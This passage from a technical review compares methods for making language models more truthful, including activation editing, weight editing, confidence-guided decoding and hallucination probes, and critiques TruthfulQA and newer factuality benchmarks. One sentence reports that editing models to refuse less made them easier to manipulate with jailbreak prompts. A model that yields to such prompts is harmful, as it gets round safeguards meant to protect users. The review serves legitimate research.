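They also resampled from different points in wrong solutions. At least one new attempt succeeded in 62.9% of cases when they resampled from the first fifth of a solution, compared with 24.9% in the last fifth. Recovery was also far more common where the model was unsure of its next words (58.3%) than where it was sure (at most 12.3%). Both these findings and FASB's result without stepping back suggest that a model rarely recovers from an error once it has built on it.

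DynaSteer has the model write a candidate sentence, then measures the sentence's average entropy to see how unsure the model was. If the entropy is among the highest 20% seen in training, DynaSteer deletes the sentence and has the model write it again with edited activations. It stops editing late in the reasoning.

DynaSteer also chooses its direction differently. The difference between the average true and false activations, $\delta$, may lie mostly along dimensions where all activations vary a lot. Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for this by using

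$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the two classes. If $\delta = (1, 1)$ and the variances are 0.25 and 4, then $w = (4, 0.25)$, and the noisy second dimension hardly counts. The strength of the edit depends on how far an activation falls short of the average for true sentences, and it is zero for activations beyond that average.

With the plain difference, activations from correct reasoning received 0.394 times the push that went to incorrect reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that this simpler kind of editing does more harm than good. Their own results don't go that far. When they put the plain difference into DynaSteer, Qwen3-1.7B still solved more problems than without editing on all three maths sets (for example, 72.6% against 69.2% on MATH500), though fewer than with the discriminant:

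| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unedited | 79.6 | 69.2 | 40.0 |
| | ITI | 81.5 | 71.8 | 37.5 |
| | DynaSteer | 82.9 | 74.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unedited | 92.5 | 84.0 | 65.0 |
| | ITI | 92.3 | 84.2 | 67.5 |
| | DynaSteer | 94.4 | 86.2 | 72.5 |

AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the 7.5-point gain there is three more correct answers. Removing the entropy check barely changed accuracy overall (two of the five maths and coding scores rose and three fell), probably because DynaSteer's strength rule already leaves most correct reasoning alone. In FASB, choosing when to edit made a clear difference to quality, but in DynaSteer the check's main benefit is that the model generates 56% fewer tokens. The main experiments don't include a version that rewrites uncertain sentences without editing the activations, so some of the gain may come from giving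 the model a second attempt.

Training still works better when enough time and memory are available. In a direct comparison, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 84.6%, compared with 82.3% for DynaSteer, but GRPO took up to 15 hours and about 160 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### Turning an edit into new weights

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, change the model's weights instead of editing its activations every time it runs. Their method looks at individual attention heads and single neurons in the MLP blocks. Each of these components has a weight matrix $W$ that turns an input $h$ into an output $Wh$. With $\hat v$ as the unit vector in the truthful direction, Steer2Edit adds

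$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^\top \hat v}{\|W^\top \hat v\|}.$$

Multiplying this out shows what the change does. The component's output along the truthful direction goes from $\hat v\cdot Wh$ to

$$\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\|W^\top\hat v\|}\right)\hat v\cdot Wh,$$

while its output in every other direction stays the same. The edit therefore works like a volume control for one direction. The value of $\lambda$ depends on the cosine between $\hat v$ and the component's typical output. It is positive for components that usually push towards truth, negative for those that usually push away from it, and exactly zero for the many components with a weak tendency in either direction.

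Unlike ITI's constant vector, this change depends on the input, because a component that contributes nothing along $\hat v$ for a given question leaves nothing to amplify. If a component that usually pushes towards truth pushes the wrong way on some question, Steer2Edit strengthens that push too. An operator also can't switch the edit on only for doubtful answers, as FASB does, without keeping two versions of the model. But the edited model runs at full speed in ordinary software.

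Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three activation-editing methods, including RepE, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They measured how often a model gave a truthful answer a higher probability than a plausible false one, and tracked average accuracy in mathematics, programming and common sense. At equal accuracy on these other tasks, truthfulness was 9.8% better on average with Steer2Edit than with the strongest of the three. Comparing methods at equal accuracy on other tasks is fairer than comparing their best truthfulness scores, because almost any edit looks better when its damage to other abilities is ignored. But the models only had to rank prepared answers, which is easier than writing true ones.

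### What edits cost elsewhere

The most visible side effect is a loss of general knowledge. In Skifstad and colleagues' truthfulness tests, Activation Addition, an older method that adds a fixed vector, lowered MMLU scores by 17 to 18 points on all three models they tried it on. Llama 3 8B's score, for instance, fell from 64.7% to 46.6%. ITI didn't lower MMLU scores on any model, but it also improved truthfulness much less.

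Fluency can suffer as well. Skifstad and colleagues measured it in a separate experiment on reducing toxic language, using perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. The effect seems to be larger in smaller models. A-LQR raised perplexity from 8.95 to 12.26 for Gemma 2 2B and from 6.74 to 8.35 for Llama 3 8B, but only from 8.61 to 8.83 for Qwen2.5 32B.

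Standard tests can also miss damage close to the behaviour that the edit targets. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, edited four models so that they would follow a supplied passage even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. This is a different aim from TruthfulQA's, though researchers describe both as reducing hallucination. They then checked how well the edited models answered from memory, first with no passage and then with a distracting one. For a question about the 1994 college basketball champions, the distracting passage named the 1996 champions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for editing with the difference between average activations:

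| Model | Follows the updated passage | Answers with no passage | Answers despite a distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17 | −1 | −21 (from 46) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +25 | −2 | −21 (from 25) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10 | −5 | −18 (from 22) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +14 | +2 | −13 (from 14) |

Three of the four models gave almost no correct answers when given a distracting passage, but editing hardly changed their accuracy without a passage or their scores on MMLU and school mathematics. All five editing methods had this weakness, even though Goyal and Daumé had included training examples without a passage to keep the models using their own knowledge. The edit apparently taught the models to rely on any passage they received, relevant or not. Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem when they edited models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most openly harmful requests,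 but became easier to manipulate with prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

A small training set might also cause trouble, because an edit along a badly estimated direction moves the activations towards something other than truth. For a rough estimate of the error, suppose each of the 128 numbers in an attention head's output varies independently with standard deviation $s$. The difference between the averages of $n$ true and $n$ false examples then contains random error of length about $s\sqrt{256/n}$. If the real difference has length $2s$, the estimated direction has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the real one when there are 20 examples of each kind, and about 0.9 when there are 248. Fisher's discriminant needs still more data, since it can't invert the covariance matrix of 128 numbers with fewer than about 130 examples per cluster unless researchers add a correction.

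In the available results, having little training data reduces the gains but doesn't eliminate them. Li and colleagues report that ITI can find useful heads and directions with as few as 40 examples. Cheng and colleagues found that FASB still beat the unedited model on TruthfulQA when trained on 496 examples, a fifth of the full set, and that its scores generally improved with more data up to about 80% of the set.

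## Comparing guided decoding with activation editing on factuality benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared CoDec directly with ITI and RepE on three Llama models without assistant training. All three methods learned from the same data, with reference answers as the right ones and the model's own mistakes as the wrong ones. The scores below are True\*Info for TruthfulQA and accuracy for the other sets:

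| Model | Question set | Greedy | ITI | RepE | CoDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 32.80 | 29.20 | 30.80 | 35.00 |
| | SciQ | 64.80 | 62.90 | 65.60 | 63.90 |
| | TriviaQA | 68.90 | 66.40 | 68.80 | 69.85 |
| | WikiQA | 23.05 | 16.38 | 21.84 | 23.05 |
| | TruthfulQA | 27.50 | 27.00 | 24.28 | 41.10 |
| Llama 2 13B | Natural Questions | 39.00 | 37.30 | 36.90 | 39.55 |
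| | SciQ | 70.50 | 67.90 | 71.30 | 71.10 |
| | TriviaQA | 76.75 | 76.10 | 75.80 | 75.80 |
| | WikiQA | 30.04 | 23.89 | 24.91 | 29.63 |
| | TruthfulQA | 28.62 | 31.17 | 28.89 | 39.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 38.35 | 32.50 | 36.20 | 38.65 |
| | SciQ | 72.60 | 68.20 | 58.60 | 72.50 |
| | TriviaQA | 73.70 | 61.30 | 63.80 | 74.45 |
| | WikiQA | 25.93 | 15.01 | 16.38 | 26.34 |
| | TruthfulQA | 25.03 | 28.39 | 23.24 | 37.84 |

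CoDec gains 11 to 14 points over greedy decoding on TruthfulQA. On the other datasets, the difference ranges from −0.95 to +2.2 points and averages +0.3. Most of these differences could be noise. If CoDec changed the outcome of 100 questions out of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about one point, so only the 2.2-point gain on Natural Questions would be distinguishable from noise, and only barely.

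Outside TruthfulQA, ITI did worse than greedy decoding in all twelve comparisons, by 4.9 points on average. RepE did worse in ten of them and averaged 3.8 points lower across all twelve. CoDec does about as well as greedy decoding on these ordinary factual questions, so it leads the editing methods almost entirely because they score below greedy decoding.

### How much of the TruthfulQA gain comes from refusals

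The TruthfulQA prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. This makes refusals easy to trigger, since a decoding method may only have to choose "I" as the first word. Refusals count as truthful but not informative, so the share of true answers is the truthfulness score minus the share of refusals.

Most of the gain in the experiment above came from more true answers rather than more refusals. For Llama 2 7B, true answers rose from 21% to 35% of all questions, while refusals rose only from 9% to 12%. True answers rose from 21% to 32% for Llama 2 13B and from 16% to 32% for Llama 3 8B, which also refused slightly less often.

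Liu and colleagues then ran a second experiment on TruthfulQA, in which every method learned from the benchmark's human-written right and wrong answers. CoDec's truthfulness for Llama 2 7B was 77.21%, against 42.40% for greedy decoding, but its informativeness was only 72.55%, against 91.42%. Splitting the scores in the same way gives:

| Model | Method | True\*Info | True answers | Refusals | False answers |
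|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Greedy | 38.76 | 33.8 | 8.6 | 57.6 |
| | ITI | 34.74 | 30.1 | 7.4 | 62.5 |
| | CoDec | 56.01 | 49.8 | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Greedy | 32.92 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 65.2 |
| | ITI | 41.66 | 37.7 | 7.1 | 55.1 |
| | CoDec | 56.70 | 51.5 | 16.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Greedy | 47.67 | 40.0 | 18.6 | 41.4 |
| | ITI | 32.27 | 27.9 | 6.6 | 65.4 |
| | CoDec | 59.58 | 54.9 | 28.9 | 16.2 |

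For Llama 2 7B, truthfulness rose by 35 points, 19 from extra refusals and 16 from extra true answers. Refusals make up about a third of the rise for Llama 2 13B and two fifths for Llama 3 8B. True\*Info overstates the gain in true answers much less. It rose by 17 points for Llama 2 7B, close to the 16 points from extra true answers. RepE is missing from the table because it barely differed from greedy decoding, changing True\*Info by at most two points.

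The same split makes ITI's worst result look a little less bad. On Llama 3 8B, ITI lowered truthfulness by 24 points, from 58.58% to 34.56%. Half of that drop came from fewer refusals, and the other half was a real loss of true answers, which fell from 40% to 28%.

CoDec probably refuses more in the second experiment because of the answers its probe was trained on. Some TruthfulQA questions have no answer, so the human-written true answers presumably include refusals, while the false ones don't. A probe trained on these answers can learn that a refusal is always right. In the first experiment, the wrong answers came from the model, and GPT-4 may well have marked some of the model's refusals as wrong because they didn't match the reference. Liu and colleagues don't say how they labelled refusals.

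The absolute scores of the two experiments aren't comparable. Greedy decoding doesn't depend on the training answers, yet its True\*Info for Llama 3 8B is 25.03 in one experiment and 47.67 in the other. Liu and colleagues say they switched to the prompt from the ITI paper for the second experiment, and its percentages fit 408 test questions instead of 420. The change in questions is too small to explain the gap, so the prompt or the grading must account for most of it. The change in set-up moved the baseline by more than CoDec's gain.

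### Why ITI loses here and wins elsewhere

ITI has done much better in other papers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, used it as a baseline for a newer editing method, and it improved every model that they hadn't already finetuned for truthfulness. The table shows True\*Info from three papers. Vicuna, like Alpaca, is a version of LLaMA 7B finetuned to follow instructions:

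| Source | Model | Unedited | ITI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | LLaMA 7B | 30.5 | 43.5 | +13.0 |
| | Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 | +32.6 |
| | Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 | +22.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 21.2 | 26.5 | +5.4 |
| | Alpaca | 30.4 | 37.7 | +7.3 |
| | Vicuna | 38.2 | 49.3 | +11.0 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 32.9 | 35.9 | +3.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, human-written answers | Llama 2 7B | 38.8 | 34.7 | −4.0 |
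| | Llama 2 13B | 32.9 | 41.7 | +8.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 47.7 | 32.3 | −15.4 |

(Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% is often quoted as a rise in truthfulness. Since the figures are True\*Info scores, they do take informativeness into account.)

Instruction tuning may be one reason the papers' results differ, since ITI's largest gains are on instruction-tuned models and Liu and colleagues tested none. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the original LLaMA 7B wasn't instruction-tuned either and still gained 13 points with ITI.

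Liu and colleagues suspected that the labels on the model's own wrong answers were noisy, so they ran the second experiment with human-written answers. ITI's gain for Llama 2 13B grew from 2.6 to 8.7 points, which is consistent with their suspicion, but ITI did worse than before on the other two models.

The two papers also used different judges. Li and colleagues graded answers with two finetuned versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI no longer offers, and Nguyen and colleagues used finetuned versions of GPT-3.5. Nguyen and colleagues say this is why their ITI scores differ from the original ones, but I doubt that it explains the whole difference. Alpaca's unedited score is nearly the same in both papers, while ITI's gain fell by more than three quarters, so the new judge would have to grade edited answers much more strictly, but not unedited ones.

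A less obvious candidate is the choice of direction. On LLaMA 7B, using the probe's weights raised True\*Info only from 30.5 to 34.8, while using the difference between average activations raised it to 42.3. Li and colleagues used the difference between averages in their other experiments. Liu and colleagues describe ITI as using directions from trained probes. If this means they used the weights, they lost most of the method's benefit. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did use the weights in their LITO experiments. Even at the best of five strengths, ITI lowered Vicuna's combined score for accuracy and truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 43.1 to 41.5 and raised that of Llama 2 Chat 13B only from 52.4 to 52.8.

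The tuning also looks suspicious. With a strength of zero, ITI is identical to greedy decoding, so a well-tuned ITI should never do much worse. Yet Liu and colleagues report a loss of 12.4 points on TriviaQA for Llama 3 8B, which would have been obvious on the roughly 400 held-out questions they had for choosing the settings. Either they didn't try low strengths, or something else went wrong. The same applies to RepE's 14-point loss on SciQ.

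Liu and colleagues' explanation is that editing disturbs the model's reasoning, while CoDec leaves it unchanged. The ITI paper has some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. When Li and colleagues pushed LLaMA 7B's activations by 20 standard deviations in random directions, the model's predictions hardly changed and True\*Info went from 30.5 to 31.2. So the model can tolerate a large push in a direction it doesn't use. Any harm probably comes from pushing the wrong way along a direction that matters for the answer.

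Two experiments would help settle this. One is to repeat the random edit on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, at the strength where ITI lost 12 points. If the random edit does as much harm, Liu and colleagues are right that editing itself does the damage, and if it does none, the learned direction is at fault. The other is to give ITI the same final check against the greedy answer that CoDec has, with ActCab scoring both answers while the edit is switched off. The current comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading activations instead of editing them from the effect of having a fallback.

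### A controlled study of instruction-tuned models

All of CoDec's gains are on models that few people would now use to answer questions. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tested whether methods of this kind still help instruction-tuned models, which do much better on TruthfulQA to begin with. The study covers 15 methods, though not CoDec, and four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The main results come from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The study also lists the base version of this model but reports no scores for it.

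Sun reports the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, which avoids the problems of multiplying two percentages. These are the scores on 100 TruthfulQA questions:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 | – | – | 61 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| Contrastive decoding | 93 | 61 | 57 |
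| ITI, best of three strengths | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| TRACE-LD | 68 | 72 | 60 |
| HiddenSteer | 58 | 60 | 53 |
| LoRA | 59 | 57 | 49 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 |

Contrastive decoding subtracts a weaker model's token scores from those of the main model. TRACE-LD, HiddenSteer and LoRA are small sets of extra weights that Sun trained to make the answers more truthful. TRACE-LD has 2.3 million parameters and adjusts the token scores. In self-critique, the model criticises its own answer and writes a new one. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 favours the most probable tokens, but less strictly than greedy decoding.

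None of the token-by-token interventions beats the temperature change, which needs no training. Contrastive decoding again shows why truthfulness alone is a poor measure. It scores 93% on truthfulness, 27 points above greedy decoding, but gives slightly fewer answers that are both truthful and informative.

On all 817 questions, greedy decoding scored 61.1%. Sun tested only three alternatives at this scale. A temperature of 0.3 raised the score by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.5), TRACE-LD lowered it by 2.0 (−4.9 to 1.1), and self-critique raised it by 3.1 (0.5 to 5.6). Only the gain from self-critique is statistically significant.

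The evidence against ITI and DoLa is therefore much weaker than the study's summary suggests. TRACE-LD's confidence interval on 817 questions extends about 3 points either way. A similar interval on 100 questions would be almost 9 points either way, so ITI's loss of 3 points is compatible with anything from a loss of 12 to a gain of 6. Self-critique's gain shrank from 12 points on 100 questions to 3 on the full set, which shows how misleading the smaller sample can be. Sun also tried ITI at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while Li and colleagues found that 15 to 20 worked best. If both use the same scale, Sun applied ITI only weakly. Sun had to reimplement both methods and names this as a limitation.

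### What the controls changed

Sun's six controls led to a checklist of seven requirements, because the control for judges became two. They are a useful way to examine other results, including CoDec's. The middle column shows TRACE-LD's change from greedy decoding unless it says otherwise:

| Requirement | Effect in Sun's tests | In Liu and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Report how much training and test questions overlap | +7.5 points after training on TruthfulQA, +1.0 after training on another benchmark | Separate questions, but from the same benchmark |
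| Use judges from more than one model family | +1.0 with a Llama judge, −21.0 with a Qwen judge | No second judge reported |
| Try at least two prompts for the judge | +1.0 with one prompt, −3.0 with another | None reported |
| Beat simple changes to temperature and sampling | A temperature of 0.3 gained 2.0 on 100 questions | No temperature settings compared |
| Report answers of matched length, and non-refusals, separately | +1.0 became +0.5 and −2.2 | Refusal rates reported, but no separate scores |
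| Give confidence intervals | −4.9 to +1.1 on the full benchmark | None |
| Repeat with at least three random seeds | Scores vary by about 1.3 points | Average of three runs, without the spread |

CoDec's 13-point gain on 420 TruthfulQA questions is too large for random variation to explain, so confidence intervals and extra seeds would hardly change the conclusion. The judge is a more serious concern. In Sun's study, the two judges' estimates of one method's effect differed by 22 points, and changing the Llama judge's prompt moved the score of the same greedy answers from 59% to 83%. Sun collected no human ratings, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate. A few hundred human ratings of CoDec's answers would be more useful than a second model as judge.

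Some of the controls are less convincing than the study claims. Sun concludes that overlap between training and test questions inflated TRACE-LD's gain about sixfold, from 1.0 to 7.5 points, when 27% of the benchmark was in the training data. But in another experiment with the same overlap, the adapter scored 1.5 points below greedy decoding, and Sun takes this to mean that more overlap hurts. These can't both be general effects of overlap. In the second experiment, no difference from greedy decoding exceeded 1.5 points, which is about the variation between seeds.

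The replacement training data is also flawed. To avoid overlap, Sun trained the adapters on 512 examples from HaluEval QA, the set with model-written false answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that HaluEval QA's wrong answers average 11.2 words and its right answers 2.3. Without seeing the questions, a classifier that used only surface features, such as length, reached an AUROC of 0.973. If Sun trained the adapters on both kinds of answer, they may have learned mainly to favor short ones. This could explain why TRACE-LD had little effect on truthfulness, in which case the result would not show how adapters trained on better data perform. The same flaw would also affect ITI if Sun took its directions from these examples.

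Sun also tested contrastive decoding at different strengths and reports that the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% at the weakest setting to 40% at the strongest. The weakest setting therefore did better than greedy decoding and the temperature change, though the main table lists only a middle setting, which scored 57%. The strength test and the main table may have used different questions, but Sun doesn't say so. As it stands, this result conflicts with the claim that no token-level method beats the simple baseline.

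Sun's analysis of TRACE-LD's behaviour is more persuasive. The adapter changed 15.3% of the 2,946 tokens that Sun examined, and more than half of those were function words such as "the" or "of". A gate should switch the adapter on only where a mistake is likely, but it was almost fully open all the time. The adapter was altering the wording everywhere, not correcting particular facts. Across 43 training set-ups, the final score stayed within a range of four points. CoDec might behave in a similar way, since it also applies its confidence score at every token. Counting which kinds of word it changes would be an easy way to check.

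### Reasoning before answering

The methods that held up best have the model do more work before it commits to an answer. In chain-of-thought prompting (CoT), the prompt asks the model to reason first. The table shows the change from greedy decoding, in points, on TruthfulQA and on 500 questions each from HaluEval QA and TriviaQA:

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
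| Llama 3 8B | TRACE-LD | −2.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| | Self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| | CoT | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TRACE-LD | +3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| | Self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |
| | CoT | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

CoT's gains on the last two benchmarks are large for both models. Its 12-point gain on TruthfulQA is much less certain, because Sun measured it on only 200 questions. Self-critique gained 12.5 points on those 200 questions but only 3.1 on the full benchmark, so CoT's gain might well shrink too.

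Sun checked whether CoT does better because it produces longer answers. A version that asked for brief thinking and an answer of one or two sentences scored 75%, with answers less than half as long as greedy decoding's. Longer answers therefore don't explain the gain, but shorter ones might, because they make fewer claims and so have fewer chances to be wrong. Sun doesn't report testing this by asking for a short answer without reasoning. Having the model rewrite its answer without criticising it first worked as well as self-critique (both scored 73.5%), so the criticism seems to add nothing.

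Self-critique gained 6 points on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 3 on the 8-billion and 13 on the 70-billion. Sun could access the largest model only through an interface, which rules out any method that reads activations. Self-critique is the only method with a reported result for that model.

Sun suggests that assistant training already achieves most of what token-level methods can, and that fixing the remaining errors requires reasoning. This is plausible, but the FASB results are evidence against it. FASB raised True\*Info from 66.5 to more than 80 on a chat model whose starting score was within the range of the models in Sun's study. However, FASB used TruthfulQA for training and a single pair of judges, so it fails several items on the checklist. Running FASB and CoDec under Sun's controls, on all 817 questions, would show whether their gains hold.

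### Problems with TruthfulQA

Much of the evidence for all these methods comes from one benchmark, Lin and colleagues' TruthfulQA, from September 2021. Its questions and answers have been public since then, so newer models have probably seen many of them in training. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that found evidence of this.

The benchmark also measures something different from what it did in 2021, when larger models did worse. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* acknowledges that by 2025 the best scores mostly belonged to the most capable models. It attributes this partly to assistant training that aims at truthfulness, and points out that a good score requires both knowledge and a tendency to state it truthfully. If every developer trained that tendency well, the remaining differences in score would mostly reflect knowledge.

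The multiple-choice versions have a more basic weakness, in that many of the wrong options are paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out is often right. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the question. The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer. They argue that older results are probably still valid, because nearly all models score higher with two options than with five or six. This is weak evidence, since guessing alone gives 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or more.

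In the new version, the wording of the answers still partly reveals which ones are right. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out right answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715, again without the questions. Negation was by far the most useful feature; without the negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. They also cite a finetuned language model with 4 billion parameters that reached 83% from the answer options alone, although such a model can use world knowledge as well as the wording.

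The right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often to deny a myth. CoDec and ITI both learn from TruthfulQA answers, so a probe could do fairly well on the benchmark by giving high confidence to denials. CoDec's answer about Einstein, for instance, which begins "There is no evidence that", is right, but a method that had only learned to deny things would have produced it too. Such a method would gain on TruthfulQA but not on TriviaQA or SciQ, which is the pattern in CoDec's results. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the model's lack of scientific facts, but the data fit both explanations equally well.

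Namjoo and colleagues have made this much easier to test. They removed the pairs whose surface features most clearly revealed the correct answer. On the 476 pairs they kept, the same classifier does hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.528. If CoDec's gain on those questions is about as large as on the rest, denial can't explain it. Questions where the myth is a denial and the truth is an affirmation would be an even stricter test.

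Scores for written answers are also hard to compare across years because the judge has changed. Lin and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on human ratings, and this judge agreed with people on 90 to 96% of answers from models it hadn't seen. Li and colleagues found that, for LLaMA 7B, the judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, with no sign that it favoured answers from the edited model. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that this judge is no longer available. Researchers have replaced it with other finetuned models or with general models that they prompt. With no method applied, LLaMA 7B's True\*Info score is 30.5 in the ITI paper and 21.2 in Nguyen and colleagues' table.

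### Factuality tests in 2026

Newer tests mostly use questions about obscure facts instead of popular myths, and some have explicit rules for refusals. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) covers fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a refusal doesn't lower it. When the company launched the test in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the October 2026 version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

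These scores show how much a model can gain by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon answered wrongly on only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. With its net score of 54, that implies about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Carbon has a higher net score than Fable despite fewer correct answers because it rarely guesses, and a good confidence score could help Fable guess less often.

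By this measure, CoDec's refusals are a benefit, not a distortion. In the experiment with human-written training answers, Llama 2 7B's net score on TruthfulQA would be −24 with greedy decoding and +27 with CoDec. Of this 51-point difference, 16 points come from more true answers and 35 from fewer false ones.

Other tests count only correct answers, so refusals distort the comparison in the opposite direction. SimpleQA Verified consists of 1,000 short factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI therefore added an instruction not to abstain and withdrew the older scores. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 72.1% on this test in December 2025, as Google DeepMind (2025) reported at the launch of FACTS,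 a broader set of tests in four parts. Gemini 3 Pro also had the best overall FACTS score at that time, 68.8%. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, its scores on the four parts range from 83.8% on questions that allow web search to 46.1% on those that involve images.

Nobody has published results for CoDec, ITI or RepE on the leading models. Researchers have tested CoDec on models with up to 13 billion parameters, ITI on Qwen2.5 32B, DoLa on LLaMA 65B (for multiple-choice questions), and Chen and colleagues' confidence-guided search over reasoning steps on Llama 2 70B. The leading models are closed, so only the companies that run them could read or edit their activations. Large open models don't have this obstacle, and training a probe for one would need only a few thousand labelled answers.

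## When the confidence signal misleads

A confidence score can be well calibrated on its test set and still be high for many wrong answers. Some kinds of error are much more likely than others to get high scores.

### Errors that come from recall

The claim that activations mainly reflect recall comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes two kinds of false answer. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", that is an associated hallucination, because Obama and Chicago often occur together in the training text. The same association would give a correct answer if the prompt asked where he taught law. If the model has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, that is an unassociated hallucination.

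To sort real answers this way, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They blocked each model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated if this change exceeded the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

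They then measured how well different scores separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama:

| Score | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probe is the best of the four in both columns, but it's much weaker on associated hallucinations. For Mistral, its AUROC was 0.63 on associated hallucinations and 0.92 on unassociated ones. An overall AUROC can hide this weakness because associated hallucinations made up only 16% of Llama's errors. They are more common for famous people. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of the answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so about three in ten errors were the hard-to-detect kind.

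Finetuning a model to refuse has the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions when it would give an unassociated hallucination, it refused 82% of such questions in the test set. But it refused only 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly.

These results leave open the possibility that activations contain information about truth beyond recall. An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), and this probe read the last layer, which did worse than the middle layers in most of the comparisons described earlier. The page views are stronger evidence for Cheang and colleagues' view. They contain no information about the answer, yet they predict unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probe does, so much of the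 probe's success on those hallucinations may come from detecting whether the person is famous.

### Errors that the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sorted errors by whether the model repeats them. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters tested on SciQ, the larger ones made about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer of the other errors. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

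The next table shows the AUROC on both kinds of error, averaged over four models and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA. For P(True), the model judges its own answer, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True":

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
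| Probe | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe combined with a second model's | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Agreement among samples does worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors because Tan and colleagues selected only errors with perfect agreement, while some correct answers have less. Drawing more samples may not help much. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), all 20 samples agreed for 68% of one retrieval system's errors on a set of multi-step questions.

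The probe loses about 0.10 on self-consistent errors, but it still beats every output-based score on them for each model and question set. The comparison may favor the probe, because Tan and colleagues trained a separate one for each kind of error. An ordinary probe is trained on a mixture of errors, in which self-consistent ones may be rare.

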